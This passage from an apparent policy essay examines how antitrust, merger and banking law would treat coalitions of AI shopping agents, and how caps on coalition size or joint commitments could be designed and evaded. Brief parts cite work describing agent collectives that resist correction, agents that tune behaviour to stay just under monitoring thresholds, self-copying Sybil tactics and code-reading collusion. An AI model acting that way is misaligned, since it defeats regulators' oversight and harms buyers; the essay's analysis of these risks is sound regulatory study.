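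Under the guidelines, genuine joint purchasing is unlikely to cause harm if the group makes no more than 15% of the purchases in a market and no more than 15% of the sales in the market where its members sell. The guidelines also allow a group to threaten to stop ordering temporarily as part of the bargaining. If the boycotters were 1,000 cafés, they would probably be safe as long as they bargained openly and stayed within both limits.

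US agencies used to publish comparable guidance, but withdrew it in 2023 and 2024. Court decisions still apply. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), for example, a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member, which sued. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because such cooperatives often save money and nobody had shown that this one had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. An alliance of agents would face more legal risk if the members it expelled could not buy groceries elsewhere on reasonable terms.

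In the US, unions and farmers have statutory exemptions. The Clayton Act of 1914 protects labour, agricultural and horticultural organisations formed for mutual help, and the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers market their produce together, but neither act mentions shoppers. In the EU, collective agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions fall outside Article 101, and Commission guidelines from 2022 extend similar treatment to some self-employed people who work alone. A coalition of delivery riders' agents might qualify, but Krier's "digital union" of residents wouldn't, because its members aren't selling their labour.

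American shoppers might do better to rely on free speech. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them more than $1 million. The US Supreme Court reversed the award in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In Cohoon's summary, the First Amendment protected all of the boycott except its few violent elements, and the state court could not make every participant liable for the merchants' losses. The Court also protected the organisers' right to read out the names of people who had broken the boycott.

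*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows the limits of that protection. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would also improve their clients' defence. The Supreme Court still treated the boycott as price-fixing, and distinguished it from the Mississippi boycott, whose participants had sought no special advantage for themselves.

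The households' boycott is uncomfortably close to the lawyers' because the households also want money and would receive it themselves. They could reply that they are customers, like the residents of Claiborne County, whereas the lawyers were competing sellers. Chang, Rakhra and Thompson (2022) describe the balance between antitrust and the First Amendment as "hardly settled".

The case would be even more complicated if the households also demanded higher pay for the supermarket's warehouse staff, because their motives would then be mixed. *Politically Motivated Boycotts with Commercial Benefits* proposes that courts judge mixed-motive boycotts under a version of the rule of reason, which would at least let the households explain their aims.

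Agents also weaken the free-speech defence, because they can organise a boycott with very little speech. An article from Middle Tennessee State University describes boycotts as organised campaigns to influence other people's choices. The organisers of the 1966 boycott had to persuade their neighbours, but an agent that cancels an order once 500,000 others have done so doesn't persuade anyone. A court might therefore protect the campaign for pledges as speech, but treat the automatic cancellations as commercial conduct.

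Petitions are safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that soliciting government action doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even when the aim is to damage a competitor. The railroads in that case had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. A million agents could probably each petition for a cap on grocery prices. But they couldn't count on the same protection for a boycott meant to add pressure, because the trial lawyers also boycotted to get a government decision, and they lost.

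### What if all the households use one agent?

In the example so far, the households have separate agents that reached an agreement. Suppose instead that they all use the same agent, and its provider organises the boycott. This resembles a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the provider as the hub and the households as the spokes.

Hovenkamp describes how software can become the hub of a sellers' cartel. At first, competing companies send their prices and costs to a software firm, which returns an aggregated summary. US law treats this as an exchange of information, which is often legal. It becomes price-fixing when each company also commits to charge the price that the software recommends, even if the software firm sells nothing in their market. By analogy, an agent that tells its users what others paid for eggs only exchanges information, but one that makes every user promise to refuse eggs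 above $4 also gets them to commit to a price limit.

In the RealPage litigation, a federal court in Tennessee let renters' claims go ahead in 2023, though under the rule of reason. It relied partly on the allegation that landlords agreed to set rents using a pool of their competitors' confidential data, believing that the competitors did the same.

The US Justice Department has since obtained a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, against RealPage. Under the terms it announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. In July 2026, the department negotiated another decree, with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used the software. Hovenkamp reports that it also prohibits exchanges of competitively relevant price information between landlords who are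 in a position to discuss prices.

*Gibson v. Cendyn* had the opposite outcome. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued hotels that used the same pricing software, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the guests in August 2025. The hotels could reject the software's price recommendations, although they usually followed them and could switch on an "autopilot" that uploaded prices directly. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong. The decision is also narrow, because the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other. On appeal, they argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with the software company restrained trade.

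A personal agent has features of both cases. Its provider, like RealPage, may hold confidential information about every participant, including the most each household would pay. A household can override the agent's recommendation, as the Las Vegas hotels could, but most people use an agent so that they don't have to make each decision themselves. An American court could therefore find support for either outcome, and it would also have to consider whether a household counts as a competitor.

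California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to address pricing software. It forbids anyone to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce another person into adopting the algorithm's recommendation. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term.

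Hovenkamp expects the law to produce a different result in a case like *Gibson*, and reports that litigants have already used it against software that sets petrol prices. But the Las Vegas hotels were free to reject the recommended prices, so a court would first have to find either coercion or a conspiracy. The households' provider could make a similar defence. If the provider passes on most of a group discount but withdraws it from anyone who rejects a recommendation, a user could still leave but would lose the discount. It isn't clear how large that loss must be before it amounts to coercion.

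European law on hub-and-spoke arrangements is stricter with businesses. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. A million users who saw a boycott notice and stayed silent would be in a similar position, but they aren't undertakings. If there is only one provider and none of the users is a business, there is probably no agreement for Article 101 to forbid.

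Britain's Chapter I prohibition, modelled on Article 101, also applies to undertakings, and the examples here all involve businesses. The CMA warns that businesses can break the prohibition by exchanging sensitive information indirectly, for instance through a shared algorithm. It has also investigated hotels' use of a data tool called STR. The law firm Osborne Clarke's update *Competition, antitrust and trade* notes that the CMA had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence to issue formal objections.

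Other rules might still constrain a single provider. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolisation. Either rule might apply if most households used one agent and its provider threatened supermarkets with a boycott unless they stopped giving prices to a competing agent. A simple demand for cheaper tomatoes would be harder to present as an abuse, especially if the households received the savings.

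### Does merger control apply when users sign up?

Merger control requires a transaction. Under EU law, somebody must acquire lasting control over another undertaking, or two undertakings must merge. In the US, the Clayton Act covers acquisitions of shares or assets. A household that installs an agent sells neither, so a provider could grow from one million users to 100 million without a merger review. Merger control would therefore not cover the feedback that Agranat and Gal describe, in which bargaining power attracts users who add to it. US courts also regard a monopoly as lawful if it results from a better product, business skill or historical accident.

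The same is probably true of the full merger of agents that Dai imagined. If a provider replaced a million separate agents with one system that weighed all the users' interests together, this would count under merger law as a change to the provider's own product, because no company would have changed hands. The users might still have lost their separate bargaining positions.

Authorities can step in when providers buy each other if the deal is large enough. Under Commission guidance, even a transfer of customers may count as a merger if it amounts to the transfer of a business with its own turnover. When Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection, an AI company, and licensed its technology without buying the company, the CMA decided in 2024 that it could review the deal, and then cleared it.

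The FTC approved the 2025 merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that Omnicom not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views, unless a client individually asked for this. Advertising agencies buy space for many clients, much as a personal agent would buy groceries for many households. An authority could similarly forbid a merged provider from starting boycotts by default, while leaving each household free to join one.

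The market for agents is already concentrated. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. This figure shows how few companies might organise a buyers' coalition. It doesn't show how much of a supermarket's trade they could withhold, because the authority defines agents broadly and many of the uses it lists, such as writing text or code, have nothing to do with shopping.

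In its press release *AI agents* (2026), the authority estimates that AI agents send online shops under 5% of their traffic, and that this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. If one provider handled half of the agent traffic at that point, it would direct 10% to 12.5% of all visits. These figures can't be compared directly with the Commission's 15% threshold for buying groups, because visits aren't purchases and the threshold doesn't apply to households. Still, a provider could dominate the market for agents long before its share of ordinary retail became a concern.

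### What did the authorities say in 2026?

The French opinion comes closest to addressing buyers' coalitions. Companies and other bodies that the authority consulted warned that algorithmic collusion could arise in online shopping if agents began negotiating prices. The authority recommends fully enforcing existing law rather than adding a new cartel rule for this. It prefers non-binding guidance where something more specific is needed, and would leave any new legislation to the EU. It also calls for vigilance about big technology companies' investments in and partnerships with competing agent developers, which may reduce competition without a full takeover.

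The authority's other recommendations would make coalitions easier to leave. It notes that agents collect long user histories, which makes switching hard, and it wants users to be able to take their data elsewhere without losing much. A household that could move its preferences and purchase history within minutes would have less reason to obey a provider whose boycott it disliked.

British regulators have concentrated on protecting the people who use agents. In March, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discussed "agentic collusion" as a risk when businesses deploy agents to optimise prices. The accompanying guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. Both assume that the household is the party that needs protection.

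The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings the CMA together with the regulators for communications, financial services and data protection. On 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together as use of the agents grows. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that bring these agents to market.

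Meta launched Muse in Britain eight days later. The CMA (2026) said Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after discussions with it, and promised to monitor how the agent works in practice. The statement concerns consumer protection and requires providers to give users clear information and easy control over what an agent does. These rules could indirectly affect the supermarket boycott. A provider that enrolled British households without telling them might mislead its customers, even if the boycott broke no competition law.

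The table applies current law to the supermarket boycott and some close variants.

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A million households agree to boycott until prices fall | Unsettled: the Sherman Act covers buyers, but the leading cases concern businesses | Almost certainly not covered: households aren't undertakings |
| The households peacefully boycott to demand civil rights | Exempt as protected speech | Not covered |
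| The households petition for a price cap | Exempt | Not covered |
| A thousand cafés boycott for lower prices | Covered: the outcome depends on how they cooperate and on their market power | Covered: probably lawful if they bargain openly and stay small |
| Two providers agree to stop their users' orders | Covered | Covered |
| One provider organises its own users' boycott | Unsettled | Probably outside Article 101; Article 102 might apply to a dominant provider |
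| Agents copy each other without any agreement | Outside Section 1 of the Sherman Act; the reach of the FTC Act is unsettled | Outside Article 101 |
| Households sign up with one provider | Outside merger control | Outside merger control |

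## How would a cap on coalition size be defined, and how could it be evaded?

No existing law caps the size of a coalition of personal agents. A legislature that wanted a cap would have to decide what to count, in which market to count it, which agents belong to the same coalition, and what to do when a coalition grows too large. Each decision affects who breaks the rule, and most leave an easy way to evade it.

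### People, purchases or computing power

Suppose the million households that boycotted the supermarket chain are 10% of the country's households. They are poorer than average, so they might make only 6% of all grocery purchases, but many live near the chain's shops, and together they account for 30% of its sales. Their agents use far less than 1% of the country's computing power. A cap of 8% would stop this coalition if the drafter counted households or the chain's sales, but not if the drafter counted all grocery purchases or computing power.

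A headcount is simple and treats everyone alike, but it measures bargaining power poorly, since a landlord with 5,000 flats counts as one person. Purchases are a better guide to what a coalition can withhold from a supplier. However, a coalition that boycotts a shop stops buying from it, so its measured share of the shop's sales falls just as it uses its power. The rule would have to use the previous year's purchases instead. Computing power is more relevant to the danger that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where groups of agents acquire abilities that no member has alone, but it hardly matters for a boycott because cancelling an order takes almost no computation.

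The drafter also has to choose the period over which to measure a coalition's share. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), which proposes measures for markets where AI agents compete for work, calculates each agent's share over a window of time. The length of that window determines whether a cap could cover Krier's flash coalitions. If a coalition controls 60% of grocery orders for one hour and then disbands, its average share over the month is less than 0.1%. A one-hour window would catch it, but might also catch many households that all order pizza before the same football match.

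Geography raises the same difficulty. The million households might be 70% of the chain's customers in one town and 2% in another. If their agents can order from anywhere in the country, the relevant market is probably national and the coalition looks small, but the market for fresh bread may be a single town.

### Thresholds from merger and banking law

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all market shares:

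HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the shares of the n competitors in percent. The index is close to zero in a market of many tiny competitors and reaches 10,000 when one has everything. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, for which the HHI is 2,600.

When competitors with shares a and b combine, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. If two coalitions with 20% each join, it rises by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, but if a coalition with 39% absorbs one with 1%, it rises by only 78. The index therefore distinguishes the two mergers that Reisinger and Zenger compare, while a flat cap would treat them the same because both produce a 40% share.

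Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the US agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either the market's HHI ends up above 1,800 or the merged firm's market share exceeds 30%. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of two coalitions with 20% of the market each would meet the second test, however the rest of the market was divided. The guidelines date from December 2023, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still presents them as current.

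These numbers are based more on judgement than measurement. According to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), the 2010 guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, and the 2023 version restored the 1,800 threshold used from 1982 to 2010. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case about a bank merger, and the Court declined to say what smaller share might also be dangerous. Nobody has comparable experience with coalitions of agents, so the first numbers in a cap would be guesses.

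The merger test can also miss a coalition that grows in small steps, which matters more for agents than for companies. A coalition with a 1% share that absorbs others of 1%, one at a time, can reach 51% without any single step raising the HHI by more than 100 points. US agencies may examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, but fifty company takeovers are easier to notice than households joining one by one.

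American banking law comes closer to a true size cap. *Title 12* of the U.S. Code bars regulators from approving a merger between banks from different states if the resulting bank would control more than 10% of all deposits in the country's insured banks. It also sets a 30% limit on the share of deposits within any state where both banks already have branches, though states can change that limit. Under the national limit, unlike under the merger guidelines, the banks can't argue that the deal would do no harm.

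But the limit restricts only acquisitions, and banks can still grow past 10% by attracting customers. According to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*, an analysis by Risk.net, the bank held 11.2% of US deposits in early 2023. It was then able to buy First Republic because the law makes an exception for failing banks. JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Annual Report* puts its share of retail deposits, by its own measure, at 11.1%, two percentage points more than in 2019. A provider of personal agents could likewise pass such a cap by signing up users. An exception like the one for failing banks would also let the largest provider take over the users of a smaller provider that collapsed.

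### Which agents belong together?

The banking limit counts a bank together with its affiliates, which are companies under common control. Ownership usually makes affiliation easy to check, but the households in a coalition don't own each other. A drafter could treat all users of one provider as a single coalition, even if they never act together. Counting only agents that have promised to act together would avoid this, but would miss a boycott that a provider starts by changing a default setting. Counting agents that behave alike would catch that boycott, but would also include agents that independently choose the same eggs because they are the cheapest.

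*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* measures who holds blockchain tokens. Every balance is public, but one holder can own many accounts, so how concentrated ownership appears depends on how the analyst groups the accounts. A regulator of personal agents would face the same problem with much worse records.

### Should the law forbid excess or tax it?

Under an outright ban, a coalition at its limit must turn away the next household, however much that household would benefit. The coalition might also break the law without recruiting anyone, because its market share rises when other people leave the market. Enforcement might be crude too, since regulators could have to choose between permitting agents to pool bargaining power and prohibiting the agents altogether. Agranat and Gal warn that it may be hard to separate the code that pools bargaining power from the code that makes an agent useful.

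Agranat and Gal would rather make the largest agent less attractive, although they admit that this would be difficult to enforce. One way is a tax. In the farm example, each member of a buying group of k people gains k/4 dollars, so a larger group is always more attractive. Suppose the government charges each member (k − 5)/4 dollars once a group has more than five members. Everyone in a group of five or more then keeps $1.25, so none of them would gain by moving to a larger group. A group of ten would pay $12.50 in total.

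To set this tax, the government needs to know how much each extra member adds to the group's bargaining power. That amount depends on the farm's costs. If those costs were flat, the tax would penalise a group that gained nothing from its size. If the government set the rate too low, rich coalitions would pay it and keep growing.

The best-known proposal for limits on agents is the "anti-agent-monopoly measures" section of *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). Tomašev and colleagues fear that a group of agents could outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction. They want to prevent any agent, orchestrator (a system that directs other agents), owner of agents or collective from amassing "an outsized amount of power and compute" in their proposed controlled economy. Entities that seek power excessively would face extra inspections, and investigators would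 find them by adapting methods sociologists use to identify powerful people in social networks. A summary table adds taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation.

Other parts of the paper describe possible automatic responses. If one collective began to monopolise resources, the market could raise that collective's transaction costs, slow its requests, or quarantine its agents and impose quotas on them.

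None of this amounts to a usable cap, because the paper doesn't specify how large a share counts as outsized, how to measure power, or what the tax rate would be. It recommends research into "levelling mechanisms" against centralisation without describing one, though it surveys many safeguards and describes many as undeveloped. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, gets slightly further. It suggests a progressive tax on agents' market share and interventions triggered by market concentration (measured by the HHI), but leaves the design to future research.

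### Staying under the limit

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold. They therefore recommend monitoring with hidden and changing triggers, as in a financial audit. Hidden triggers may work for deciding whom to investigate, but a secret cap would make a poor legal limit. Households can't obey a cap nobody has told them about, and officials could use it to punish whichever coalition they disliked.

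If the cap is public and set at 10% of households, the simplest way to evade it is to split a large coalition into smaller ones. Suppose nine coalitions each have 9.9% of households, and each publishes the same rule that it will buy nothing for a month from any supermarket that raises its prices by more than 2%. They don't need to communicate. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 882, which US agencies would regard as unconcentrated, yet a supermarket that raises its prices by more than 2% loses 89% of its customers at once. If the nine counted as one coalition, the HHI would be above 7,900.

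A drafter could respond by treating everyone who follows the same rule as one coalition. But then a newspaper columnist who advised readers not to pay more than $4 for eggs might create an illegal coalition if enough of them followed the advice.

Overlapping membership also makes a coalition's size hard to measure. A household might belong to a grocery alliance, a tenants' alliance and a parents' group. If officials count it fully in each, the shares add up to more than 100% and the HHI loses its meaning. If they count it as a third of a member in each, a coalition with 24% of households could cut its measured share to 8% by asking every member to join two dummy coalitions.

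A headcount is even less reliable when one party can pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A coalition of 300 people in a town of 1,000 has a 30% share. If it registers 500 invented residents who appear not to be members, its share drops to 20%. Invented people who buy nothing wouldn't affect a measure based on purchases, but a real buyer can still split its purchases among several names. A buyer with 20% of a market adds 400 points to the HHI, an index of market concentration, whereas four apparent buyers with 5% each add 100.

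Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect as agents learn to imitate people. Requiring users to log in helps only a little, because a banned person can open another account. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can also copy themselves or create sub-agents. An official who counted agents instead of their principals would therefore learn almost nothing about a coalition's size.

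A separate cap on each product would also miss the combined pressure that Agranat and Gal describe, where an agent buys a modest share of each of several products that one retailer sells. The drafter could instead limit a coalition's share of each supplier's total sales. But five families who buy a small farm's whole crop would account for 100% of its sales. The rule would therefore need an exemption for small groups, and large coalitions could try to qualify for it by splitting up.

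### Why ties between pairs are hard to cap

Perhaps the law could limit the ties that hold coalitions together. Suppose two households' agents promise each other, "If yours joins a boycott, mine will too." Few people would call two households a coalition. But if one of them has a similar promise with a third household, a boycott can spread to all three, and then to everyone else connected by such promises.

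Mathematicians study this with random graphs, which are networks whose ties form by chance. In the simplest model, agents have c ties on average, and each new agent reached by following ties outwards from a starting agent has on average c further ties. If c is below one, this process soon stops reaching new agents, so all connected groups stay tiny. If c is above one, it may keep reaching more agents, and one connected group, called the giant component, contains a substantial share of all agents.

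Its share S of the population follows from a short argument. An agent is outside the giant component only if none of its ties leads there. With c ties on average, the probability of this is e^(−cS), so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

At c = 2, the solution is S ≈ 0.80. In a country of ten million agents, an average of two promises each would therefore connect about eight million of them without anyone planning it.

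Real ties aren't random, because people's friends tend to know each other. Newman solved a version of the model in which some ties form triangles, in *Random graphs with clustering* (2009). If Anna's agent has ties with Ben's and Carla's, a tie between Ben's and Carla's completes the triangle but connects nobody new. A clustered network therefore has a smaller giant component than a random network with the same number of ties. If every tie belongs to a triangle, Newman's equation becomes S = 1 − e^(−cS(2 − S)/2), and the two versions compare as follows.

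| Average ties per agent | Share in the giant component, no triangles | Share in the giant component, all ties in triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% |

Clustering makes the largest group considerably smaller, but in this model the threshold stays at one tie per agent. Social networks probably lie between the two columns, since Newman reports that the chance that two of a person's friends know each other is typically tens of percent. In simulations with three ties per agent, *Random Networks with Tunable Degree Distribution and Clustering* finds that the giant component seems to break up only when this chance reaches about 60%.

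An enforcer might try to break up the group by cancelling promises at random. Models give different results on whether clustering would help the group survive this. In Newman's model, a clustered network survives the loss of more ties because triangles provide alternative routes. *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks* (2009) finds that clustered networks break up after losing fewer ties in other model networks, when the clustered and unclustered versions are matched on how many ties each agent and its neighbours have.

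Limiting the number of ties each agent may have wouldn't solve the problem either. With a limit of two, all ten million agents could still form a single ring. With a limit of one, no group could be larger than a pair, so three flatmates couldn't all make binding promises to each other about their shared groceries.

A limit on the size of each group works little better once memberships overlap. Newman's *Properties of highly clustered networks* models people who belong to one or more groups. If agents form groups of 1,000 in which everyone has a tie with everyone else, Newman's condition implies that a giant component, a connected network containing a sizeable share of all agents, appears once about one agent in 2,000 belongs to a second group. The average group then has only about one member who also belongs elsewhere. A law that capped groups at 1,000 members would therefore also have to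 ban almost all double membership to keep the groups separate.

These results describe who is connected, but connected people may not act together. A boycott passes along the chain of promises only if every promise is unconditional. Real promises might expire after a week or exclude boycotts that a household dislikes, and a person who belongs to two groups usually can't commit one to follow the other. The 80% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how far a boycott could spread than to a forecast. Even so, an official who inspected any one promise, or any one group of 1,000, would also need a map of the ties to know whether it belonged to a network of eight million.

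### An identity registry and its cost in privacy

Tomašev and colleagues propose a central, tamper-proof directory in which every agent has a unique cryptographic identifier. No agent, including one created by another agent, could enter the market until the directory had linked its identifier to its owner's verified legal identity. This would make it much harder for one household to pose as many.

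To enforce a cap on coalitions, officials would need a record of each agent's promises and memberships, because the directory alone wouldn't show who acts with whom. A cap on purchases would also require a record of what each household buys. Tomašev and colleagues also want permanent logs of agents' transactions and decisions, so that investigators can trace harm to its source. Anyone who could search both the directory and the logs could find out which tenants had organised against their landlord and which families had joined a boycott. Political groups have good reason to fear such lists. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the civil rights organisation to hand over its members' names, because members had already lost their jobs and been threatened with violence after being exposed.

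A system can check that people are unique without recording their names. Shahidi and colleagues describe "proof of personhood" schemes, such as the World Foundation's, which scans a person's iris and then lets them prove through an app that they are a distinct human. They think this can prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, and preserve privacy, but only if most people adopt it. A household could then join each coalition under a different pseudonym, and officials could count each coalition's members without learning who they are.

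If households used a different pseudonym in each coalition, officials couldn't tell whether two coalitions had the same members. If households used the same pseudonym everywhere, officials could see the overlap, but they could also see every coalition each household had joined, and a few details such as an address might be enough to identify the household. Cryptographic methods can in principle count the overlap between two membership lists without revealing either list, but they depend on coalitions submitting honest lists, and a coalition trying to evade the cap has no reason to submit one.

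A narrower cap would need much less information. If agents had to identify their provider when they placed an order, supermarkets could report what share of their sales came through each provider, without naming any customers. A legislature could then limit how much of a supermarket's trade one provider may direct. That limit would cover a boycott organised by a single provider, but not the nine coalitions that follow the same public rule, or a chain of promises between households that use different providers.

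## Which joint commitments could be banned, and would a ban work?

A size cap limits only the number of members in each coalition, so it misses the nine coalitions that follow the same public boycott rule. A legislature could instead ban certain joint commitments, which are promises or programs that bind several agents to act together in stated circumstances. These commitments range from a shared price limit to a permanent merger, and banning some would do far more harm than banning others.

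### Six kinds of commitment

Coalition members may commit to fixed common terms, such as never paying more than $4 for a dozen eggs. Such a commitment may do outsiders little harm when shoppers make it, but if landlords' agents all commit to a minimum rent, tenants pay more. A ban on common terms would also stop the 10,000 residents from offering the factory a single price for its emissions.

Agreeing on a common price achieves little unless members will refuse a worse one, so they usually also need a collective refusal to deal. The supermarket then loses sales, and bystanders are hurt too if the boycott closes a hamlet's only shop. But an agent that can never refuse an offer can't bargain, and a general ban on collective refusals would also cover political boycotts that American courts protect. A narrower rule could let members refuse to buy until they get a better price for themselves,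 but forbid refusals meant to hurt a third party, such as refusing to buy until the chain closes the hamlet's branch.

Households might also tell the supermarket chain that they will buy its groceries only if its property division lowers their rents. All-or-nothing offers across unrelated markets let a coalition that is strong in groceries win concessions in housing. Other tenants could then lose flats to people whose only advantage is where they buy their groceries. But package deals are useful when one side can't pay the other. A town council can't sell planning permission, but residents might accept a bus depot if it comes with a new bus route.

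Exclusivity is a promise to buy from only one supplier, or through only one coalition. It stops rival farms from competing for the members' business and makes it harder for rival coalitions to recruit. But it can also encourage investment, since a farm may be willing to buy a second field only if ten customers have promised to buy from it at harvest.

Penalties for leaving keep people in a coalition after they have stopped agreeing with it. They also make the coalition's threats to outsiders more credible, since fewer members will give up halfway through a boycott. Some penalties are reasonable, though. If ten households order a shared solar array and one pulls out, the other nine have to pay more, so it is fair to charge the household that left enough to cover their loss.

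Finally, agents could irrevocably merge their objectives, as Dai imagined. Outsiders could never again deal with the members separately, and a court would have no members left to release from their promises. A ban would give up some savings on bargaining, but people could get many of them from an arrangement they can later end.

Almost every joint bargain involves shared terms and joint refusals, so banning them outright would come close to banning coalitions. Irrevocable mergers and heavy exit penalties are better targets, because most useful bargains don't need them and a coalition has to treat its members better if they can leave.

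### When courts refuse to enforce a promise

The gentlest remedy, and the oldest, bans nothing. Courts simply decline to enforce the promise.

In the 1880s, an association of shipowners tried to drive the Mogul line out of the tea trade from China. It undercut Mogul's freight rates and gave a 5% rebate to merchants who shipped only with its members. In December 1891, the House of Lords held in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* that the agreement gave Mogul no right to sue. Most of the judges also thought that the shipowners couldn't have enforced it against each other. In Lord Watson's words, an agreement of this kind is "not binding upon any of the parties to it if he chooses to withdraw".

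The Spectator reported the following week that the case raised the wider question of whether the law could reasonably punish people for combining to do what each may do alone. The same question applies to households that boycott eggs together, since nobody objects when a single household stops buying them.

Courts can seriously weaken a cartel by refusing to enforce its agreement, because members are usually tempted to cheat. In the earlier quantity-setting example, if all ten sellers restrict their sales, each sells 5.5 units at $65 and earns about $303. If one secretly sells 30 units instead, the price falls to about $40, but that seller earns about $915. If no court will make the cheater pay damages, the other members need another way to enforce the agreement.

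They often find one. Shipping cartels survived for more than a century after the *Mogul* case, and the EU withdrew their exemption from cartel law only in 2008.

American labour law shows the same weakness. Employers used to make workers promise not to join a union, in what critics called yellow-dog contracts. In 1917, the Supreme Court let a coal company enforce these promises against union organisers, who had never signed them. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stopped federal courts from enforcing such contracts, which helped outsiders as well as the workers who had signed. But employers could still dismiss workers who joined a union, because that didn't require a court. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 banned those dismissals.

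Having courts refuse to enforce a coalition's commitments takes little effort, and officials don't have to find the coalition first. But it works only against people who would otherwise go to court to enforce them, and AI agents may rarely need to.

### Programs that read each other

Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might base their decisions on each other's source code, which would allow commitments that people can't make. The idea goes back to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which applied it to the prisoner's dilemma.

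Suppose two translators, Maria and Tom, each have an agent that quotes once for the same client's work. Each agent can hold to a high rate or undercut it. The table shows how much each translator gains or loses compared with ordinary competition, with Maria's figure first.

| | Tom's agent holds | Tom's agent undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent holds | $200, $200 | −$100, $300 |
| Maria's agent undercuts | $300, −$100 | $0, $0 |

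Maria earns $100 more if her agent undercuts, whatever Tom's agent does. The same is true for Tom, so both agents undercut, neither translator gains anything, and the client gets a competitive price.

In Tennenholtz's version, each side submits a program to a computer that runs both, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both translators' agents submit the same program, which holds if the other program's text is identical to its own and undercuts otherwise. Both programs then hold, and each translator gains $200.

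If Maria's agent submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so Tom's program undercuts. Maria then gets $0 if her program undercuts too, and loses $100 if it holds. Both are worse than the $200 she gets from mutual restraint, so she has no reason to deviate, and neither does Tom. The argument works for any prisoner's dilemma, because a deviator can get at most the payoff from mutual undercutting, which is always lower than the payoff from mutual restraint.

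Human cartels usually rely on punishing a cheat later, which works only if the members expect to keep dealing with each other. Under this kind of joint commitment, the punishment comes in the same transaction, before the cheat has earned anything, so the translators could collude on a single job even if they never expected to deal with each other again.

Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Their programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. For example, the shared program could have Tom's side always hold while Maria's undercuts 60% of the time. On average, Maria would gain $260 and Tom only $20, but Tom would stay because he would get nothing if he left. The proof covers only one player deviating at a time, so a group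 of members might still do better by leaving together.

Matching programs do not make collusion inevitable. If both agents submit a program that always undercuts, neither gains by changing its own, so ordinary competition is also an equilibrium.

Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs following the same rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

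A sturdier program undercuts unless it can prove, within a set length limit, that the other program will hold. When two such programs meet, each needs a proof about the other before it can hold. A theorem in logic by Martin Löb implies that both will find such a proof if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this.

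Another method is simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that holds without simulating with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both translators use it, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 runs on average and both agents hold. Against this program, a translator whose agent always undercuts would earn $300 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise, or $15 on average.

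This simple version doesn't extend to larger groups. With three members, each run has a 95% chance of simulating two others. That starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs can grow without end. A coalition of 10,000 would need a more elaborate design.

### Deposits that no court has to collect

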